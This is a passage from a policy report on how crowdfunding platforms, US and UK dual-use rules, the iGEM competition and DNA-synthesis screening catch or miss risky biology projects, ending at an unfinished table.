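When a project is reviewed matters as much as who reviews it. Manifund's staff can stop a payment, but by then an open proposal has been on the public site for as long as it took to attract donors. Stopping the payment can still prevent accidents, because no one has yet bought anything with the grant, but it comes too late for an information hazard. Manifund sensibly sends regrants that are unsuitable for publication to funders that can keep the details private. But someone has to spot the problem before the page goes up, and the applicant, who is best placed to do so, may not know what to look for.

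### Built to catch fraud

Indiegogo has most of the powers that a biosafety screen would need. No project can start until the company accepts it. Under Indiegogo's *Creator Guidelines*, the company can require regulatory permits when it sees elevated risk, hold back part of the money and release the rest in stages.

Indiegogo uses these powers to look for other risks, and those it names include undelivered rewards, money laundering, shaky finances and links to people behind banned campaigns. If the retired teacher with the tomato plants applied, Indiegogo might ask for her bank details and proof of identity, but its standard checks don't cover how she planned to keep mould spores inside her spare room.

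GoFundMe's enforcement record shows the same priorities. Its software flags suspicious pages for analysts to examine, and anyone can report a fundraiser. GoFundMe's *EU DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2025) counts 18,980 user reports in the European Union, which led to 648 actions, 509 of them for fraud or financial crime. None of the categories was for biological or research risks. GoFundMe typically acted about 15 hours after a report.

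Reporting works for fraud because ordinary people can often recognise it. For example, a neighbour may know that the sick child in an appeal does not exist. But few donors can judge laboratory safety, and those who can may never see the page. A platform that relies on reports will therefore learn about unpopular biology projects more reliably than about dangerous ones. Kickstarter, for instance, received complaints about Glowing Plant because the project was unpopular.

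Payment companies also check projects, and they can overrule a platform. Kickstarter explained in *An Apology* that its payment processor, Stripe, had suspended a growing number of campaigns that Kickstarter had already approved. Kickstarter had tightened its rules on mature content largely to match Stripe's, then reversed course when its users objected. GoFundMe also uses Stripe, along with Adyen and PayPal. A processor's rule can therefore apply to several sites, which would help with applicants who move to the laxest platform. But processors have even less contact with the laboratory than platforms do, and one that finds biology projects hard to judge may refuse them all.

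### What help can unaffiliated applicants get?

The one serious attempt to contain Glowing Plant came from a community laboratory. The team began its work at BioCurious, a shared laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area where members of the public can do biology. BioCurious had few guidelines, but one was that members must not let their results escape. Its co-founder Raymond McCauley told Dzieza that he had offered compromises, such as letting the team stay if it designed plants that could not survive in the wild. The team declined and used its Kickstarter money to set up its own laboratory.

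BioCurious had therefore asked about the risk that worried the critics, but a large payment with no safety conditions allowed the team to avoid the question. If Kickstarter had made the payment depend on the laboratory's agreement, the team would have had a strong reason to accept containment or argue openly for an alternative. Kickstarter could have done this without a biologist on its staff.

Amateurs in a community laboratory also work around other people, who can notice an unlabelled dish or ask why a door is open. This supervision is voluntary, however, and a member who dislikes the house rules can leave. Dzieza described such laboratories in 2013 as essentially unregulated as long as nothing got out. McCauley worried that amateurs had less to lose than large companies, though he thought hobbyists develop a professional ethic over time.

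Community biologists have some reason to police one another, because one reckless project can bring restrictions for everyone. When Kickstarter's ban became public, Landrain (2013) posted *Kickstarter bans project creators from giving away genetically-modified organisms* to a mailing list for amateur biologists, blaming a "lack of responsibility" in the Glowing Plant project and calling for humility.

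Community laboratories also have codes of conduct and a biosafety handbook, which help beginners who want to work safely but don't know how. A platform could easily ask applicants to promise to follow them, but the value of that promise depends on how well the applicant understands them. A funder would learn more from a letter by a laboratory manager who has seen the work.

People who need a formal decision can turn to a commercial biosafety committee, which reviews work for clients without a committee of their own, but the fee is likely to be an obstacle. uBiome expected to pay thousands of dollars for a private ethics review, and a similar fee for a biosafety review could use up a typical Experiment grant. Amateurs already complain that review requirements like these shut them out. A platform that wants independent applicants to get a proper review will probably have to pay for it or add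 the fee to the fundraising target, and reserve reviews for the few projects that need them.

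## What does institutional dual-use review catch, and whom does it miss?

Governments and universities built dual-use review to catch risky projects by honest scientists who depend on federal money. Experts review the plan before the work begins, and the government can refuse to pay for it. The system has much less control over work funded from other sources, and it barely covers amateurs. In July 2026 the US government replaced its dual-use rules with a policy that covers far more kinds of research but doesn't close this gap.

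### From lists of agents to a definition of risk

The United States first set rules for dual-use research of concern in 2012, when federal agencies began checking the projects they funded. A 2014 policy gave universities and other research institutions part of the job. In 2017, new guidance added a separate review for experiments that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. By January 2023, officials had found only three proposed lines of research risky enough to need that review, all on influenza viruses, according to WFDD (2023), a public radio station in North Carolina.

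In May 2024 the White House widened its rules for risky pathogen studies, though not as far as it had proposed the year before (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) set a start date of 6 May 2025, which gave universities a year to prepare. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained of "substantial new burdens" on researchers and their committees.

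On 5 May 2025, one day before the new rules were due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for another policy to replace them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then suspended projects that it thought met the order's definition. It also told everyone with a grant to review their ongoing work, as the University of Maine explained to its researchers. The White House had promised new restrictions within a few months, but the deadlines passed without any, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that September. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, and NIH announced it eight days later.

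Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explained to members of a federation of US biology societies. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) starts instead from what the research could do. Work counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions:

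- It involves a biological agent and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which hosts it can infect and recreating an extinct agent.
- It could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an overloaded health system, heavy losses in agriculture or an information hazard.

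This covers far more organisms than a list could, because a biological agent can be any microbe that harms people, animals or plants. Even the leaf mould on the retired teacher's tomatoes qualifies. Her project would still pass easily, because she isn't trying to change the mould. But unlike checking whether a species is on a list, which anyone can do, reaching that answer requires understanding the project.

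The policy also has a wider category, *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, for work that could lead to one of the same outcomes. A project qualifies if experts in the field would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". If they would consider it technically possible but highly unlikely, the project falls outside the category. Agencies may never fund dangerous gain-of-function research, but they may fund a potential case after an independent body has checked that it doesn't meet the stricter definition.

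### How a proposal moves through the system

A plant pathologist at a US university might seek a federal grant to study a fungus that attacks crops. One of her experiments might change which plants the fungus can infect. Before applying, she must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. If she answers no, an official at her university certifies the application, and it goes to the agency like any other.

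If she thinks the project might qualify, she takes it to her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who know the life sciences and have no conflict of interest. Together they write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the work, they then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan might change the experiment, limit who can enter the laboratory or arrange to warn a journal before she submits her results. It has to keep the project out of the banned category, and tighter security can't make a banned experiment acceptable.

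The agency then checks her attestation and can flag a problem that she and the university missed. It sends potential cases to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government whose members should include microbiologists, biosafety specialists, ethicists and law enforcement officials. The panel should make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the papers, or within 30 days for some urgent projects. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has argued that this will stop funding agencies from assessing their own work. That is a real improvement, although the researcher and her university still make the first assessment.

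If she gets the grant, the university's committee must check at least once a year that she is following the plan. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

The independent panel may also audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which researchers state that their work is not of concern, but it could comply without auditing any. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years. False statements could also expose them to claims under the law against defrauding the government, according to *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (Baer, 2026).

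It is unclear how much of this system exists yet. Baer counts from 20 July and calculates that agencies had to set up the panel by 18 October and issue guidance by 17 November. Huxiu gives 26 October for the panel, apparently counting from the later public announcement. By 5 December, the government did not seem to have announced either, but agencies may have made progress without publicising it. Agencies could also argue that the guidance isn't late, because another passage in the policy allows 180 days for it. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees.

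Delay hurts the researchers already affected by the 2025 order, because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* keeps their projects on hold until the agency has set its own requirements.

### The same project without a federal grant

The pathologist could instead raise $5,000 online for the same experiment. Her university must still evaluate the project if it receives any federal money for life science research, because the policy then covers all such research at the institution, regardless of who pays. If the project turns out to be dangerous or potential gain-of-function research, the university must include it in an annual report to its main federal funder. If she is a key member of a federally funded project, she must disclose the outside support.

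Institutional review could cover many crowdfunded projects. In the old data from Experiment, about four in five campaign creators were at educational institutions, though probably not all of those institutions were American or federally funded. Baer considers this reach "among the policy's most consequential features".

However, the ban itself applies only to federal funding. If the crowdfunded experiment is dangerous, the university has to report it, but the policy only encourages the university to have procedures for stopping it. Many universities will presumably stop such work anyway, to protect their reputation and their relationship with federal funders. But a small project could start and finish between two annual reports. A university also can't report or stop an experiment it doesn't know about. The University of Waterloo in Canada would know, because its research office vets campaigns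 on Experiment, but a university without such a rule might find out only after the money arrives.

Suppose instead that one of the pathologist's former students does the experiment in his garage, with the same $5,000 and no federal money. The U.S. Government "strongly" encourages research institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal money later. This warning gives a biotech start-up some reason to comply, but little to someone who never plans to apply for federal money.

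Even this encouragement may not extend to a hobbyist who has never set up a business or other organisation, because he may not count as a research institution. The policy defines the term broadly enough to include companies, societies and one-person businesses, so it probably includes many community laboratories. A hobbyist working alone would also struggle to follow the advice, which calls for a committee of five.

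| Who does the work, and who pays | Must someone evaluate it? | Who outside must hear about it? | What if it is dangerous gain-of-function research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University scientist with a federal grant | Yes | The agency, and the independent panel for potential cases | The government may not fund it |
| Scientist at a federally funded university, paid by a crowd | Yes | The university's main federal funder, once a year | The policy encourages the university to stop it |
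| Company or community laboratory with no federal money | No, only encouraged | Nobody | It may hurt later bids for federal money |
| Hobbyist with no organisation | Probably not | Nobody | The policy probably has no effect |

The rules for possessing the most dangerous agents still apply to everyone in the table, but they cover only particular organisms and toxins.

The government acknowledged the gap in the policy's first footnote, writing that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take further legislation. It has asked a group of agencies to explore ways to manage the risks of privately funded work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Advisers had discussed the problem years earlier. Karmella Haynes, a biomedical engineer on the government's biosecurity advisory board,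 thought a broadly applicable policy would be ideal but considered enforcing one "beyond our charge", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022).

A House subcommittee held a hearing on 16 September (House Science Committee, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity*, 2026), but no bill extending the ban to private money seems to have followed.

Biosafety review also misses people without NIH support. NIH requires the universities it supports to have a biosafety committee for certain work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, but people without that support have no such duty. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed extending these rules to a much wider range of biological hazards, including natural microbes that cause disease in humans. The draft would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports. It also excludes genetically modified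 plants, so a new Glowing Plant project would probably not be covered, even at a university.

### What can slip through inside a university

The ban exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Otherwise, scientists may use software to design new forms of biological agents, and the restrictions apply only when someone proposes to make them in a laboratory. There is a good argument for this exemption, since a design alone can't infect anyone and a broad ban could catch much useful work on vaccines and enzymes.

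But computer work is also where AI has helped novices most, and publishing a design can create an information hazard before anyone enters a laboratory. For now, the government plans to have a White House office convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology (Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The group is not meant to review individual projects, so a funding platform would have to decide for itself whether to fund someone who wants to build a design tool.

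The process also depends heavily on the researcher's first answer. The university and the agency both check it, but neither knows the experiment as well as she does. She has reasons to hope the answer is no, since a yes means more paperwork and perhaps three months of waiting, and a no has at most a one-in-four chance of being audited. The threat of losing five years of funding should discourage outright lies.

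Institutional review does less to prevent honest mistakes. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University quoted in Huxiu, points out that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The policy partly addresses this by requiring researchers to keep evaluating their work after it starts. That makes sense for a pathologist who can recognise an unexpected result, but it would work less well for a novice using AI, who may be confident but wrong.

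Committees reportedly approve nearly every project they see, though this claim rests on reputation rather than a firm figure. A high approval rate would be hard to interpret. Most biology is harmless, and a committee may have persuaded a researcher to drop a worrying experiment before approving the rest. But members may also approve projects because they don't want to obstruct their colleagues. It would help to know how often committees change a plan and whether outside experts would have made the same decisions.

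The new federal panel must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which should show how often it turns projects down. The policy doesn't require university committees to publish their decisions, so the public will probably learn more about the few cases that reach federal review than about the many that don't.

### The dispute over burden and vagueness

Many researchers accept that some experiments need outside review but say they can't tell which ones the new policy covers. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the distinction between dangerous and potential gain-of-function research ambiguous and complained that the definitions are broad while the penalties are high. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules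 On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall told Reardon she thought the aim was to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research.

NIH's response to the 2025 order gives these worries some weight. It paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Some of the others studied antibodies and did not work directly with pathogens, according to Huxiu. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, ASM (2025) wrote that NIH had halted standard experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than four decades. The letter also described disagreements within the government over how to interpret the order.

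ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, defends the policy in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. It adds that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research and does not ban the development of essential medical products. Bhattacharya, announcing the policy in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), emphasised that the government had never before explicitly prohibited dangerous gain-of-function research.

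A single standard is easier to find than several, but this one isn't clear yet. The policy doesn't put a number on "substantial risk" or "non-trivial likelihood", and it doesn't work through examples of projects that do and don't meet the standard. Two careful committees could easily disagree about the pathologist's fungus. Good guidance could solve much of this problem, so the critics may have been judging an unfinished system.

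The critics have a stronger argument when they say that restrictions can block useful research. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. Wrongly stopping a project can also do harm. If NIH halts useful tuberculosis research, patients may wait longer for a drug, but this harm is less visible than a laboratory accident because nobody can identify those patients.

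Scientists whose federal applications stall may look for private money, and open platforms are among the easiest places to ask. Some will have harmless projects that were held up by a vague definition, and others will have projects that reviewers were right to stop. A platform should therefore ask whether another funder has refused or paused the work, and why. The answer would be useful evidence, but a pause alone wouldn't show that the project was dangerous.

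### The UK's approach

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, relies more on conditions than on bans. Its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026, covers work that could cause harm through either misuse or accidental release. The statement is also more explicit about computational work, and its examples of research that may carry a misuse risk include AI-driven experimental design without human intervention and unrestricted access to certain predictive tools. A computational project that the US ban does not cover could therefore face questions from UKRI.

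Applicants must identify these risks themselves, as in the United States, but they have less to fear from disclosing them. UKRI promises that declaring a risk "will not prejudice funding decisions" and that it will fund the work if it has suitable safeguards and oversight. This approach probably gets more honest answers from people who are unsure, but it depends on reviewers noticing when the proposed safeguards are too weak.

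UKRI can ask for another expert opinion, require a formal risk assessment before work begins, or make funding conditional on approval by a local safety committee. It can also reserve the right to check on the project later. An open funding platform could set most of the same conditions, because it also decides when to release the money.

The statement covers only research that UKRI funds, so, like the US policy, it does not apply to a crowdfunded amateur. But UK law fills part of the gap. One law that UKRI lists forbids anyone to possess certain animal pathogens without a licence, and another requires people working with certain pathogens to notify the safety regulator and assess the risks. Those duties depend on the pathogen rather than the funder, so they would also apply to an amateur in Britain who had one of these pathogens and paid for everything herself.

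## How does the iGEM student competition review its projects, and where does that fall short?

A private organisation with no legal powers can still review biology projects if the people running the projects want something from it. The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM) has reviewed student projects this way for more than fifteen years. Its review seems good at steering well-meaning students away from familiar hazards, but it has been worse at noticing unfamiliar ones. It also relies on universities and supervisors, which some people on open funding platforms don't have.

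iGEM began in 2003 as a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *Meeting report*. It is now a non-profit that runs the world's biggest contest in synthetic biology, in which people engineer organisms to do new things. The Hoover Institution counted 4,600 students in 400 teams from nearly 50 countries in 2025. A team typically plans its project in spring, does the laboratory work in summer and presents the results in Paris at the end of October.

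iGEM's review is probably the closest existing model for an open funding platform. One private organiser oversees many small projects in many legal systems, and most participants have little experience. iGEM's caseload is also realistic for a platform. Experiment averaged about 220 campaigns a year early on, and only half were labelled biology.

### How a project moves through the review

iGEM sorts projects by risk before experts look at them closely. According to an older version of iGEM's website, last updated in 2022, it bans some activities completely, including experiments on people, work with dangerous pathogens and the release of engineered organisms. Others, such as work with animals, get extra scrutiny. Most teams use only common organisms and genetic parts from a pre-approved "White List", which iGEM revises every year.

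Suppose a team wants to make yeast that changes colour in polluted water. The team needs no special permission if everything it plans to use is on the White List. If one genetic part comes from an unlisted organism, the students must submit a check-in form explaining how they will obtain and use it safely. According to iGEM's *Check In* (2020), students had to wait for approval before starting that part of the work, and the organisers expected to answer most forms within a few days.

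Every team also completes a safety form describing its risks and precautions. iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2021) set deadlines in June for the first version and October for the final one. iGEM encouraged students to write the form themselves, but a supervisor had to sign the final version. Under iGEM's *Responsibility* (2017), approval gave a team permission to take part but did not certify that its project was safe or legal.

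Two companies did much of the checking, according to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, a paper on iGEM's safety programme. One used software to screen the genetic parts for hazards. The other had certified biosafety professionals read every project twice, when most teams were about to start laboratory work and when most had finished. These reviewers passed serious concerns to iGEM's Safety and Security Committee, whose volunteer members include scientists and current and former regulators.

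Under its *Rules of Conduct* (2019), iGEM could bar a team that broke the rules from winning awards, remove it from the competition or report it to its university. Safety also counts towards medals and has its own prize. In 2008, when iGEM first made teams answer safety questions to qualify for a medal, 16% had a safety section on their project website. By 2011 every team had one, according to iGEM's history of the programme. The students clearly responded to the requirement, though a web page doesn't make a laboratory safer.

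Most of these details come from the rules of 2017 to 2022. iGEM's *Judging Handbook* (2025) confirms that the White List, the check-in form and the final safety form were still in use last year. The committee reviews each final form, and anyone can then read it online. The handbook also adds a rule that high school teams must stay within the White List, so they can't use animals, human samples or organisms that need more than basic containment.

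Judges can report suspected violations to iGEM. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026), committee members review the safety forms during the year and deal with the judges' concerns at the final event. It is unclear whether the two companies still do the same checks.

### The gene drive that reviewers missed

A *gene drive* is a genetic change that passes to more offspring than normal inheritance allows, so it could spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use them against disease-carrying mosquitoes, but an accidental release could affect a whole ecosystem.

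In 2016 a team from the University of Minnesota tried to build a gene drive in yeast, along with a second drive to reverse its effects. The students got some components to work but did not produce a functional drive. They had thought about safety and openly discussed the ethics. But iGEM did not learn about the gene drive until the team arrived to present the project. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022), in *iGEM and Gene Drives*, call this a near miss.

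The team had filled in its safety form, and a certified professional had reviewed it without raising a concern. The university's biosafety office didn't know about the gene drive because it didn't require people to report one. iGEM's screening looked for pathogens, invasive species and regulated materials, and the project involved none of these. Millett and colleagues think many biosafety professionals had not heard of gene drives in mid-2016. Each of these checks relied on someone recognising the hazard, so they all failed for much the same reason.

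iGEM's experts had discussed gene drives in September 2015. They expected to have several years to write a policy, but a student project appeared within 11 months of a key paper. Once they knew about it, they moved quickly, drafting a rule at the 2016 event and publishing it the following February. Teams now need a special exception to work on gene drives. Before getting one, they must discuss their plans with an experienced gene drive researcher and a current or former regulator.

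The first version of the rule confused some teams. In 2017 and 2018, six teams declared gene drive projects that turned out not to involve gene drives, so iGEM rewrote its definition. These false alarms were probably a minor drawback of a rule that made teams ask about their projects. By early 2022, no team had done gene drive research in the competition since the Minnesota team.

Millett and colleagues suggest that the extra paperwork may have discouraged teams. Deterring dangerous projects would be a success, but leading researchers did not consider even the Minnesota project dangerous. The rule may therefore have prevented some useful and fairly safe work, though nobody can count the projects that students never proposed.

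### Risks that don't involve disease

In 2018 a team from Bielefeld in Germany planned to engineer bacteria to recover metal from electronic waste. The students realised that someone might use the same bacteria to damage working electronics. Their original design would have made a poor weapon, but they still switched to capturing metal from mine water.

The students were able to find this risk themselves because earlier teams at their university had worked on dual-use problems. Other students may be less prepared. Of the 249 people the Bielefeld team surveyed, mainly students, 61% did not know the definition of "dual use" and 60% did not know whom to contact with a concern. People who answer a survey about dual use are probably more interested in the subject than average, so the real figures could be worse. If a form simply asks whether a project is dual-use, many applicants may answer no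 without understanding the question.

In another case from 2018, the check-in form worked well. A European team planned to buy a gene from a disease-causing bacterium from a Canadian supplier. The strain listed on the form differed from the one the students had first mentioned. This mattered because export rules covered only one of the two strains, even though the gene had the same function in both.

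Canadian officials on iGEM's committee helped look into the export rules but couldn't determine whether the shipment needed a licence. A formal answer might have come too late for the competition, so the students found a supplier that didn't need one. The committee and the university had already judged the biological risk manageable. iGEM later took the question to the Australia Group, the countries that coordinate these export controls. A platform's staff could easily copy iGEM's form, but they would struggle to get this much help from government officials.

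iGEM also benefits from letting students test other people's safeguards. In 2017 a Canadian team found a weakness in DNA suppliers' screening and then worked with the industry to strengthen it.

### The science fair's rule about place

The International Science and Engineering Fair, a contest for school students run by the US non-profit Society for Science, puts much more weight on where the work happens. The society's *Potentially Hazardous Biological Agents* rules forbid students to culture such agents at home, even microbes from the lowest-risk category. Students may collect samples at home if they take them straight to a suitable laboratory.

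Work with even the lowest-risk microbes requires a basic laboratory and a trained supervisor. More hazardous microbes require a better-equipped laboratory, usually at a research institution, and the fair prohibits work that needs higher containment than that. A review committee must approve most projects before experiments begin, and any later change before the student makes it. A few studies, such as fermentation with baker's yeast, need only a written risk assessment.

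The retired teacher with the tomato plants would break these rules. She could study diseased leaves at home, but she couldn't grow the mould in her spare room or introduce it into her garden. The rule seems harsh when the mould is already common in the town's allotments, but it is easy to apply, because a platform employee who knows nothing about mould can still ask where she plans to grow it.

A project's location is much less useful for judging the risk of deliberate misuse. A rule against home laboratories wouldn't have stopped the Minnesota students, who had a university's support, and it wouldn't cover someone designing a hazardous protein on a laptop. The fair now requires a research institution's biosafety committee to approve gene drive work, but this helps only if the student or supervisor recognises that the project involves a gene drive.

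The fair has also started to deal with proposals written by AI. Society for Science's *Final Changes for 2026-2027* lets students use AI as a resource if they cite it, but bars them from using it to write their research plan. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce by reading the plan. iGEM has a better test of what students understand, because judges can question each team for 20 minutes. But this happens after the laboratory work, when a misunderstanding may already have caused an accident.

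### What would work on an open platform?

The White List and check-in form should transfer most easily to funding platforms. A list of approved materials has an advantage over a list of banned ones because anything new goes to a reviewer by default. A platform's list would need to cover genetic parts and activities as well as organisms. In 2013, 90% of iGEM teams reported engineering an organism from the lowest risk group, but about a third used genetic material from a higher one. The Minnesota project also shows that an unusual experiment can involve common organisms.

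Supervisors are harder for a platform to replace. Most of the early creators on Experiment worked or studied at an institution, so a platform could often ask for a supervisor's signature, but an unaffiliated applicant may have nobody qualified to sign. iGEM has faced the same problem with some community laboratory teams. It told teams without a review committee to consult the policies, experts and other resources on its website (iGEM, 2018). This advice is useful but doesn't replace an independent review, so even iGEM had no good solution for the applicants who would worry a platform most.

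Even when a project has a host institution, the institution knows only what people tell it. iGEM tries to compensate by comparing several accounts of the same project. Reviewers can read the team's safety form and public website, and they may hear more at optional workshops. Students who leave something out of one account may mention it in another, so this should catch many honest omissions. But someone who wanted to hide a dangerous project could lie consistently or stay out of the competition.

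Volunteer time also limits review. If all 400 teams submit two versions of the safety form, that makes 800 forms a year, not counting check-ins. Gillum, a member of the committee, warned around 2019 that reviews were becoming more complex and that events like iGEM needed more biosafety professionals. Millett and colleagues doubt that review by individual experts can grow with the field, because some subjects have very few experts.

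iGEM has never relied on volunteers alone, either. Besides the two companies, it had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, to expand its safety work. A platform should probably expect to pay its reviewers. Experts may happily help students for free but feel differently about checking strangers' funding applications all year. iGEM's calendar also tells volunteers when most of the work will arrive, whereas a platform may receive a difficult proposal at any time. The quick replies to check-ins suggest that this is manageable if reviewers answer a narrow question about one material or activity. Researchers have since used past iGEM projects to test how well reviewers judge risk, which matters for deciding what to ask them.

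A platform has one advantage over iGEM in that it controls money applicants need before they start. If it finishes its review before paying, it can intervene before anyone spends the money. iGEM can refuse a check-in, but it awards medals after the experiments are over. By the time it discovered the Minnesota gene drive, withholding a prize could not have prevented a laboratory accident.

iGEM's influence fades further when the contest ends. Under iGEM's *Do not Release* (2021), teams could not deliberately take an engineered organism outside the laboratory, even inside a device meant to contain it. The same page warned that getting government permits for a release would probably take longer than the whole competition. A team that wanted to use its organism outdoors would therefore reach the riskiest stage after iGEM had handed out the prizes. From then on, safety would depend on the law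 and on whoever hosted or paid for the work, which could be a crowdfunding site.

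## Can platforms rely on DNA suppliers to stop dangerous projects?

Platforms can rely on DNA suppliers to stop only some dangerous projects. A supplier that screens its orders can recognise dangerous genetic material that a platform's staff would miss, but many risky projects never order any. No US federal law requires suppliers to screen orders from privately funded customers. A platform can partly make up for this by requiring grantees to use suppliers that screen, but it still has to check proposals for risks itself.

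### What happens to an order

Biologists often buy DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. The company makes the molecule and ships it to them. Governments favor checks at this stage because it is when a computer design becomes physical material.

Suppose a crowdfunded researcher wants to develop a cheap test for a bacterial disease and orders one of the bacterium's genes. A supplier with a good screening system would handle the order roughly like this:

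1. Software compares the order with known sequences of concern, which are genetic sequences that contribute to an organism's ability to cause disease or to a toxin's effect.
2. The supplier checks who the customer is. A basic check covers the email address, the institution and the delivery address.
3. If the software flags the order, an employee investigates. They might ask what the gene is for, request a licence or contact the university's biosafety officer.
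4. The supplier ships the order or refuses it, and tells the authorities about any concern it can't resolve.
5. The supplier keeps a record of the order, the customer and the decision, so that investigators can trace the material later.

Flags make screening expensive because a person has to deal with each one. Some are false alarms, and screening also misses some worrying orders. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, attribute these errors partly to incomplete reference data. They add that suppliers use different lists and cut-offs, so two companies may treat the same order differently.

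Small suppliers may not be able to afford their own screening system. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation, offers them an open-source tool called the Common Mechanism, or Commec. Experts from four continents helped develop it, and IBBIS based the tool in Switzerland so that it wouldn't look like any one country's system.

### The US rules, from advice to a funding condition

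In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that gene synthesis was dual-use. Private organisations then began working on ways to prevent misuse and had screening software by the mid-2000s, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 to agree on voluntary standards.

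The government's first guidance, which was also voluntary, followed in 2010. It asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to look for sequences of at least 200 base pairs that were unique to regulated organisms and toxins. The government announced a broader update in 2023. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains that the update covers RNA as well as DNA, orders as short as 50 nucleotides, and harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. The new guidance also advises customers and makers of DNA-printing machines.

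In April 2024, the White House issued a screening framework under which anyone with federal life science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that met baseline standards. The first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days after that date, the executive order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research also required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

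During the wait, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, urged Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. Its supporters ranged from the heads of major AI companies to AI sceptics. They accepted that the evidence on AI's present-day biosecurity threat was "genuinely mixed", but pointed out that the case for screening was decades old and didn't depend on any view of AI. They also wanted records kept of orders that looked harmless, because investigators might later need to trace a threat that had passed the initial check.

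The replacement policy finally arrived on 5 November 2026. It requires people and organisations with federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified "Adherent Suppliers". NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do to qualify:

- put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
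- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The biggest improvement is that someone other than the supplier will test whether screening works. NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and probe both suppliers and screening systems for weaknesses. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, as 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. But Endy warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money it needs. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027.

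### Privately funded buyers

Officials wrote that agencies should implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that nothing in the policy enforces this. The 2025 executive order had aimed to extend screening to research without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that such research makes up 25% of US research on human pathogens.

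A scientist at a federally funded university will probably have to use certified suppliers even for a crowdfunded project, since NTI reports that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Penalties include losing federal funding for up to five years. An amateur with no federal money can buy from any supplier.

Many amateurs will still happen to order from a supplier that screens. A company that sells to both universities and the public may find it simpler to screen everybody, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes the policy will push companies to do so. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and without that expense it can undercut more careful competitors.

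Congress could close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would require every supplier selling to US customers to screen its orders, and would test that screening through audits and adversarial tests. On 12 November, NTI was urging the sponsors to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. If S. 3741 hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

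Other governments have mostly issued advice or proposed laws they have not yet passed. The table draws mainly on *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

| Measure | What it asks of suppliers | Status |
|---|---|---|
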